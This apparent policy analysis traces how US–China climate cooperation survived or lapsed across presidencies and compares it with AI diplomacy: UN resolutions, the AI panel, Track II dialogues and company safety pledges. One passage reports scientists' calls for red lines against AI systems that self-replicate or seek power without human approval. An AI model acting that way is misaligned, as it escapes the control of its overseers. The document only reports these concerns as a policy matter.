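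Nine months later Beijing treated it as optional, suspending climate talks on 5 August 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, along with the military contacts and other work described earlier. The new working group had not yet begun regular work. Kerry and Xie kept in touch informally until Biden and Xi agreed in Bali that November to resume talks, but Kerry did not go to Beijing for full talks until July 2023.

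Both countries continued their domestic climate policies with little interruption. Eleven days after the suspension, Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest package of climate spending the United States had ever passed. Chinese officials kept drafting the methane plan that Beijing had said in Glasgow it intended to develop before the UN talks of November 2022. They published it a year late, on 7 November 2023, the last day of talks between Kerry and Xie at Sunnylands. The timing suggests that the talks helped get it published.

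A week later the envoys released the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2023), in which the two countries decided to "operationalize" the working group announced two years earlier. They also agreed to "restart" a forum on energy efficiency and intended to "recommence" dialogues on energy policy. Hultman, Cui and colleagues judged in *The new U.S.-China climate statement* that the Sunnylands agreement continued the earlier ones and contained substantial new areas of commitment.

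For about a year the arrangements worked. Officials had set a mid-2024 deadline for an event on climate action by states and provinces, and they held it in Berkeley that May. The working group met in Washington the same month and in Beijing in September. By then John Podesta and Liu Zhenmin had replaced Kerry and Xie, who had both retired. The group could therefore continue without the two friends who had created it, at least while both governments wanted it to.

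### How much of the old wording returned

Each revival produced a new text. The next table compares the three written under Biden with those of the Obama years.

| Subject | Obama, 2014–2016 | April 2021 | Glasgow, November 2021 | Sunnylands, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier US–China statements cited | Each new statement cites earlier ones | None | April 2021 statement | Both 2021 texts |
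| Standing body | Climate Change Working Group | None | A new working group, planned | The 2021 group, to start work |
| "Common but differentiated responsibilities" | Yes, in 2014 and 2015 | No | Yes, in the part on the UN talks | Yes |
| Carbon capture | One large project in China | A topic for discussion | A topic for cooperation | At least five large projects in each country by 2030 |
| HFCs | Joint work on a phase-down | Both to carry out the Kigali Amendment | No | Kigali Amendment and standards for cooling equipment |
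| States, provinces and cities | A joint summit and a declaration | No | Possible role in the working group | Three clauses and an event in 2024 |
| Clean Energy Research Center | Yes, in 2014 and 2016 | No | No | No |

Under Biden, the two countries returned to most of the subjects of the Obama-era statements, but did not revive the statements themselves or the institutions. The April 2021 statement recalls the two countries' "historic contribution" to the Paris Agreement without naming any of the joint statements preceding it. One reason may be that the earlier targets were out of date. Biden was about to promise a 50–52% cut in emissions by 2030, and Xi had already moved China's target date for peak emissions from "around" 2030 to before 2030.

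When talks revived after the 2022 suspension, by contrast, the two governments opened the Sunnylands statement by reaffirming their two statements from 2021. Biden and Xi had both been in office then, so neither had to adopt a predecessor's promise. Two revivals are thin evidence, but the return of the AI talks in 2026 fits the pattern, since Trump and Xi did not present them as continuing anything Biden had agreed.

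One phrase did survive the change of president, because a treaty preserved it while the two governments were not issuing joint statements. The principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which is important to Beijing, holds that richer countries should do more because they have emitted more. In 2014 Obama and Xi compromised by adding the words "in light of different national circumstances", which implied that a country's duties could change as it grew richer. Negotiators then put almost the same phrase into the Paris Agreement. It was missing from the April 2021 US–China statement but returned seven months later in Glasgow.

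### The second withdrawal

Trump ordered a second exit from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025. The agreement's initial three-year restriction on withdrawal no longer applied, and the exit took effect on 27 January 2026. Nilsen and Paddison, in *The US is sitting out the most consequential climate summit*, reported that the administration had also fired the last US climate negotiators and eliminated the State Department office that employed them. Biden's envoys could still draw on that office after Trump's first term, but the next president will have to rebuild it.

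Trump has also gone further than in his first term by leaving the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests. The Senate approved the convention 92 to 0. He announced the exit on 7 January 2026, and it takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026). Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both.

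Experts quoted by Carbon Brief disagree about how hard rejoining would be. Sue Biniaz, a lawyer who helped design the Paris Agreement for the United States, is persuaded by the argument that the Senate's 1992 approval still counts. If it does, a president could rejoin the convention 90 days after filing the papers, and the Paris Agreement 30 days after filing for that. Joanna Depledge of the University of Cambridge believes that a new Senate vote would be necessary and that there is "no way back now". No court has ruled on the question.

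The US–China working group has lapsed. It has no American co-leader, and there is no sign that it has met since January 2025, though neither government appears to have announced its end. Climate was "notably absent" from the agenda for Xi's state visit in September 2026, according to the preview *AI, trade, Taiwan and climate* (2026), although it had been a main subject of his previous state visit in 2015. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* reports that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen that month to increase production of refined petroleum products, but gave no specifics or timetable.

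The group's full name is the Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s, so a president who wanted to revive it in January 2029 would have less than a year of that decade left.

Fewer Americans outside the federal government can continue the work than in 2017. America Is All In, a coalition that includes states, cities and universities, still takes part in the UN process, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Talks Resumed This Week in Germany*. California is still interested, but in June 2025 Trump signed a measure cancelling the federal permission it needed to phase out new petrol cars. Washington can therefore weaken a state's own climate policies, which are most of what the state can offer Beijing.

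China has found other partners. Mathiesen and Weise (2025), in *With US out of picture, EU tries to fill the climate void*, describe the European Union's attempt to take Washington's place. A China–France working group first met in May 2026, less than six months after the two presidents' joint statement, and plans a second meeting in Paris in 2027 (Xinhua, *China-France Working Group on Addressing Climate and Environmental Challenges*, 2026). In June, China's environment minister told other governments that the UN process would not stop or slow down "because of the absence of individual countries" (AsiaOne, *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says*, 2026). But the UN talks in November ended without a formal agreement.

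### Did the statements change anything?

The two countries' records on the main promises are mixed.

| Promise | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US emissions 26–28% below 2005 by 2025 | 2014 | Missed; only about 20% lower in 2024 |
| US power-station emissions 32% below 2005 by 2030 | 2015 | Met around 2019, although the Clean Power Plan never took effect |
| $3 billion from the US for the Green Climate Fund | 2015 | Obama and Biden paid $2 billion; Trump cancelled the rest |
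| China's carbon dioxide to peak around 2030 | 2014 | On course; the International Energy Agency expects a peak before 2030 |
| About 20% of China's energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 | 2014 | Almost met by 2024 |
| Chinese emissions trading from 2017 | 2015 | Trading began in 2021, for power stations only |
| 2035 targets covering the whole economy and all greenhouse gases | 2023 | Both governments announced one |

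There is strong evidence that emissions would have gone the same way without the statements. American power companies reached the Clean Power Plan's goal about eleven years early, under Trump, who had repealed the plan, because gas and wind had become cheaper than coal. Xi made his most ambitious promises, a peak before 2030 and carbon neutrality before 2060, in September 2020, when Trump was in office and no climate talks were taking place. China builds solar panels, batteries and electric cars because they reduce its oil imports and earn money abroad. The promises in the statements were also modest. A peak "around" 2030 allowed China's emissions to rise for 16 years, and DW's *US withdrawal from Paris Agreement comes into effect* (2026) points out that global emissions were still rising a decade after Paris.

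There is also evidence for the opposite view. China had refused to name a date for its emissions peak until 2014, when it named one in a joint announcement with the United States. Many governments had waited to see whether the two largest emitters would act, and by the time the Paris talks opened, some 186 countries had put forward their own plans. China's target for 2035 also suggests that Sunnylands had some effect. In September 2025 Xi announced a cut of 7–10% from the peak. The target covers the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, as Kerry and Xie had agreed, even though Trump had been in office for eight months and Washington could no longer hold Beijing to the agreement. Analysts thought the cut far too small for the Paris temperature goal, which Kerry and Xie had also written into the Sunnylands statement.

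The statements probably affected the treaty that other countries joined more than they affected the two countries' own emissions. Depledge told Carbon Brief that an American departure would have seriously threatened global climate cooperation ten years ago, but no longer does. If she is right, the US–China deals mattered most before 2017, and the treaty could continue without the United States by the time it left for good.

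### Where AI differs

Biden was able to rejoin the Paris Agreement in 2021. It had reporting rules, national targets and a yearly conference that Chinese and American delegates attended whether or not their presidents were on good terms. No global treaty on AI has both countries as members, so a president who lets the SI Dialogue lapse will leave the successor with nothing comparable to rejoin. A global treaty might be less necessary for AI, though, because a deal between the two countries would cover more of the problem. They build most of the world's strongest AI models but produce less than half of its carbon dioxide.

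Military value is a greater obstacle. *Beyond political cycles* (Peng and Zhang, 2026), published by the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports that Stephen Orlins, president of the National Committee on US-China Relations, argued at an event in October 2026 that most green technologies should not be national security concerns. Nobody could plausibly argue the same for advanced AI, which both armed forces want. Orlins also welcomed the AI dialogue at the event, but handing over a methane inventory is much less risky than explaining an AI failure to a rival. Even so, strategic rivalry need not end talks. Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100% in May 2024, within a week of the climate working group's meeting in Washington, and the group met again in September.

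Climate promises are also easier to check from outside than AI promises. Although the United States has stopped reporting its emissions to the UN, Robbie Andrew of the Norwegian research institute CICERO told Carbon Brief that independent groups can "get pretty close" to official estimates of carbon dioxide using energy data. Emissions from farming and of other gases are harder to estimate. Outsiders have no equivalent of coal or gas sales data to work out what an unreleased AI model can do. If AI talks lapse, each government will quickly know less about the other's behaviour, which did not happen with climate.

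When governments stopped cooperating on climate, companies continued much of the work because they could make money selling cleaner technology. Carbon Brief cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese clean-technology companies at the failed UN talks in 2026 showed that parts of the transition were continuing. In AI, the most profitable products are also the source of the risk. Developers do spend money on safety, and a bad accident would hurt them, but a lapse in official talks would not slow the technology. California could help again, since developers there must already report serious safety incidents to the state. But a governor could not discuss nuclear command with Beijing, and would face far more opposition in Washington over sharing a company's AI failures than Brown did over clean energy.

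AI talks may be less vulnerable to American party politics than climate cooperation has been. Washington broke off climate cooperation only after Trump was elected, and the one revival after a change of president followed the election of a Democrat. The AI talks lapsed when Trump replaced Biden, but Trump then restarted them. A Democrat taking office in 2029 would have little reason to drop them, and a Republican would inherit them from a president of the same party.

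## International texts and unofficial contacts

The United States and China have both joined several international texts on AI, though no AI text is as strong as the Paris Agreement. Scholars, scientists and former officials from the two countries also hold Track II meetings, in which they do not speak for their governments. These texts and meetings could in theory preserve an understanding under a US president who has no interest in it.

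### Who joined what

The table covers the main texts on civilian AI. It omits the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, which the United States voted against in 2025.

| Text | Date | US president | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit | November 2023 | Biden | Joined | Joined |
| US-led UN resolution | March 2024 | Biden | Led | Co-sponsored |
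| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Biden | Joined | Did not join |
| China-led UN resolution | July 2024 | Biden | Co-sponsored | Led |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Trump | Did not join | Joined |
| UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Trump | Let it pass without a vote | Let it pass without a vote |
| UN appointment of the panel's members | February 2026 | Trump | Voted against | Voted for |
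| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Trump | Joined | Joined |
| Shenzhen Outlook of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum | November 2026 | Trump | Joined | Joined |

Cooperation was closest in 2024. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports that China and 122 other countries co-sponsored the American resolution, which promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The United States was one of more than 140 co-sponsors of the Chinese resolution, which urged rich countries to help poorer ones build and use AI (Razdan, South China Morning Post). China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two texts complementary and thanked Washington for its part. Neither text deals with military AI, so neither reinforces the Lima pledge.

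Co-sponsoring the Chinese resolution did not restrain American policy. The resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment for AI. On the day the Assembly adopted it, Fu attacked the Treasury's plan to limit American investment in Chinese AI and chips. The limits took effect before Biden left office. Because the resolution had not constrained Biden, Trump had no need to repudiate it.

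The two governments switched positions between the Seoul and Paris summits. China took part in the Seoul talks in May 2024 but did not sign the resulting statement, The Independent reported. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the 27 countries whose ministers did sign, including the United States. In Paris nine months later, China signed, while the United States and Britain refused. The Paris signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other things, according to DW. Biden's officials had used that phrase in his 2023 executive order, in the UN resolution and at the Geneva talks. China endorsed it three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order.

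Both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the American endorsement noteworthy after the US refusal in Paris, and the wording partly explains it. The Paris signatories had asked for stronger governance through a "global dialogue" (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025). The Indian text describes its main initiatives as voluntary, promises respect for national sovereignty, and does not contain the words "safety" or "risk" (Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

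At the same summit, Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", and he warned other countries against "purely symbolic" international efforts. The United States then endorsed a non-binding declaration, as did China. A participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) found almost no Chinese attendance because the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year, so the shared endorsement does not show that the two sides had much contact.

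China had a better chance to shape a text when it hosted APEC in November 2026. Many had expected it to use the year to promote AI regulation, but the leaders' text only praises APEC's efforts to advance discussion, such as its own AI initiative, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). The Chinese outlet City News Service gives the document more weight in *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026), presenting it as a four-year roadmap that covers AI governance, but notes that APEC's commitments are non-binding.

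### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two AI bodies have continued over American objections, which no bilateral arrangement could do. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and nobody called for a vote. The American delegation was willing to vote alone that day. It demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

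Six months later Washington did object, forcing a recorded vote on the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that it lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The American representative called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China voted in favour, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, and asked the panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue.

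The United States still went to the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its speaker, a senior adviser from Kratsios's office, talked about adoption and economic growth (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). China sent its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, to speak on "Bridging AI Divides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Delegations came from 163 countries. The main output was a summary by the two chairs, described in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Chairs write such a summary themselves, so it commits no government.

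Even so, the panel could be useful at a handover. Its members serve in a personal capacity, so Washington's vote did not remove the Americans among them. Their terms end on 11 February 2029, three weeks after the next US inauguration. The Assembly will have to choose a new panel at about the time a new president takes office, and that president's officials may have to take a position on it, which they would not have to do if an understanding quietly lapsed. The Dialogue is less secure, because its mandate so far provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

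Neither body can do much for US–China cooperation unless the two governments are already cooperating. The panel's first report estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Specialists at a Brookings forum in July 2026, whom Tanner and colleagues quote anonymously, doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the two countries first worked together on specific problems, such as incidents involving freely downloadable models. On that view, the UN process would depend on a bilateral deal and could not replace one.

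Each government is also building international groups without the other. In July 2026, 29 countries signed China's agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Washington runs Pax Silica, a partnership on chip and mineral supply chains with 24 signatories. Participants at the Brookings forum worried that the two groups would lead other countries to see AI governance as a choice between Washington and Beijing.

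### Meetings outside government

Some Track II talks have been running longer than any official AI dialogue. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, draws on seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security. That dialogue must have begun around 2019, so it has continued through two changes of US president. The table lists the meetings since January 2025 that have some public record.

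| Date and place | Meeting | Participants | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Shanghai | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Chinese and Western scientists, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao | A joint statement |
| Summer 2026, Shanghai and Beijing | Several Track II discussions on AI | Experts from both countries, including Samm Sacks of New America | None known |
| 25 August 2026, Beijing | Third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue | About 40 Chinese officials, scholars, and American business and policy figures | The Chinese host's summary |

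The International Dialogues on AI Safety first met in Britain in October 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The participating scientists publish what they agree on, which most Track II groups do not. In Shanghai the signatories, who could not bind any government or company, asked governments to require evidence of safety from developers and to agree on "red lines" that no AI system may cross.

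The August 2026 meeting was a Track 1.5 dialogue, which officials attend alongside private participants. The Communist Party's international department and the Asia Society host the series. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) reports that the previous session took place in June 2024, so there was none in 2025, when official AI talks also stopped. Dialogues closer to government seem to have depended more on relations between the two governments. This one did resume, under the department's new head, Liu Haixing.

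Safety institutes connect the United States and China less than their shared subject suggests. Ten countries, including the United States but not China, and the European Union set out to link their institutes in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Chinese institutions formed their own safety association in February 2025, while the renamed American centre began testing Chinese models as those of an adversary. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Tanner and colleagues name no American organisation that accepted. Triolo's idea that existing safety institutions could staff the incident channel would require these bodies to start working together with almost no history of cooperation.

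Companies have one joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government announced in May 2024 that 16 developers, including American and Chinese firms, had signed them. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks unmanageable, with advice from governments and safety institutes. A new president cannot revoke the pledge because companies made it, but no outsider can enforce it. Direct contact is harder to trace. The Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023, and nothing comparable appears to have become public since January 2025. Conditions for such meetings are poor. By September 2026 the Trump administration was accusing Chinese companies of copying American models and threatening sanctions, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

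### From private meetings into official texts

The best-documented case of an idea passing through Track II concerns the military contacts that Beijing cut in August 2022. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council after the cutoff, told KPBS that her side "floated some ideas" in Track II meetings about who should talk and on what subjects, then took them back into formal channels and negotiated. Biden and Xi announced the result at Woodside. Beran was directly involved and describes each step, so her account is good evidence that the method can work. But the ideas came from the White House, and using private meetings this way while the official route is closed requires an official who wants to send a message.

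Shanahan told KPBS that the Lima agreement on human control of nuclear decisions "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". He took part in such talks, so he has direct knowledge of them but also a reason to think well of them. The United States and two allies had already made a broader promise in 2022, so the idea did not come from Track II. The talks may have persuaded Chinese specialists that the pledge was safe to accept, which would help explain why Beijing changed its position. No Chinese official is known to have confirmed this.

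Unofficial contacts may also have influenced a Chinese text. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists' dialogue called for red lines against AI systems that copy themselves or seek power without human approval. That September, a Chinese standards body working under the Cyberspace Administration published a safety framework that warned of self-replicating, power-seeking AI. The overlap is striking, but researchers in many countries shared these fears, and the drafters are not known to have credited the meeting. Participants at the Brookings forum said that Chinese AI law has also adopted the three risk categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) of the International AI Safety Report, which scientists began after Bletchley.

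Unofficial dialogues also adopt official language. In 2024 the Track 1.5 dialogue had a general theme of sharing perspectives on urgent issues. In 2026 its theme was "Constructive Strategic Stability", the formula Trump and Xi had adopted in May. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that the channel could help both countries better understand the consensus reached by their leaders. If that is its purpose, it will follow whatever the current leaders have said and is poorly suited to preserving an understanding they have forgotten.

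### Authority and show

Critics can object that the participants in all of these meetings cannot commit their governments to anything, and that the hosts publish little. The Chinese account of the August 2026 dialogue describes the exchanges as candid and in-depth and reports a speech by the party official in charge, but gives no proposal on AI. The criticism that such efforts are for show is strongest against official ventures such as China's new AI organisation, which speakers at the Brookings forum called an optics exercise, with no Western members and few clear commitments.

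Organisers and regular participants reply that the meetings are useful because they lack authority. Sacks told KPBS that people speak more candidly because they "don't feel the need to come to any consensus that would become public". Beran, the incoming president of the National Committee on US–China Relations, which runs several of these dialogues, cites the return of military talks as proof. Former officials also argued in July 2026 that AI talks give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That argument may persuade Congress, but it gives Beijing a reason to share less in the talks.

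Their reply is partly fair, but it leaves outsiders no way to judge the meetings except by whether officials later act on what they heard. A discussion with no published result could have helped prepare an agreement or achieved nothing, and the public could not tell which. In 2025 American officials did not act on what they had heard, and the official talks lapsed even though unofficial contacts continued.

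On this record, international texts and private meetings keep people in contact and vocabulary in use, but do little to preserve commitments. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" outlived Biden's executive order and became one of the four themes of the Global Dialogue in 2026. But no international text or private meeting obliged either government to hold AI talks or repeat the Lima pledge. Support for the pledge in US policy has also weakened. In June 2026, as Tanner and colleagues note, Trump rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, which was the document behind the rule against using AI to remove the human from nuclear decisions.

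Keeping experienced people involved matters more on the American side. Many of the US officials who handled China under Biden left with him. Beran now works at an organisation that brings Americans and Chinese together, and she knows how the military talks were restored. If the president elected in 2028 hires people like her, they will bring Chinese contacts and remember what the two governments agreed. If not, they can still brief the new team, as one person tried to do during Trump's transition.
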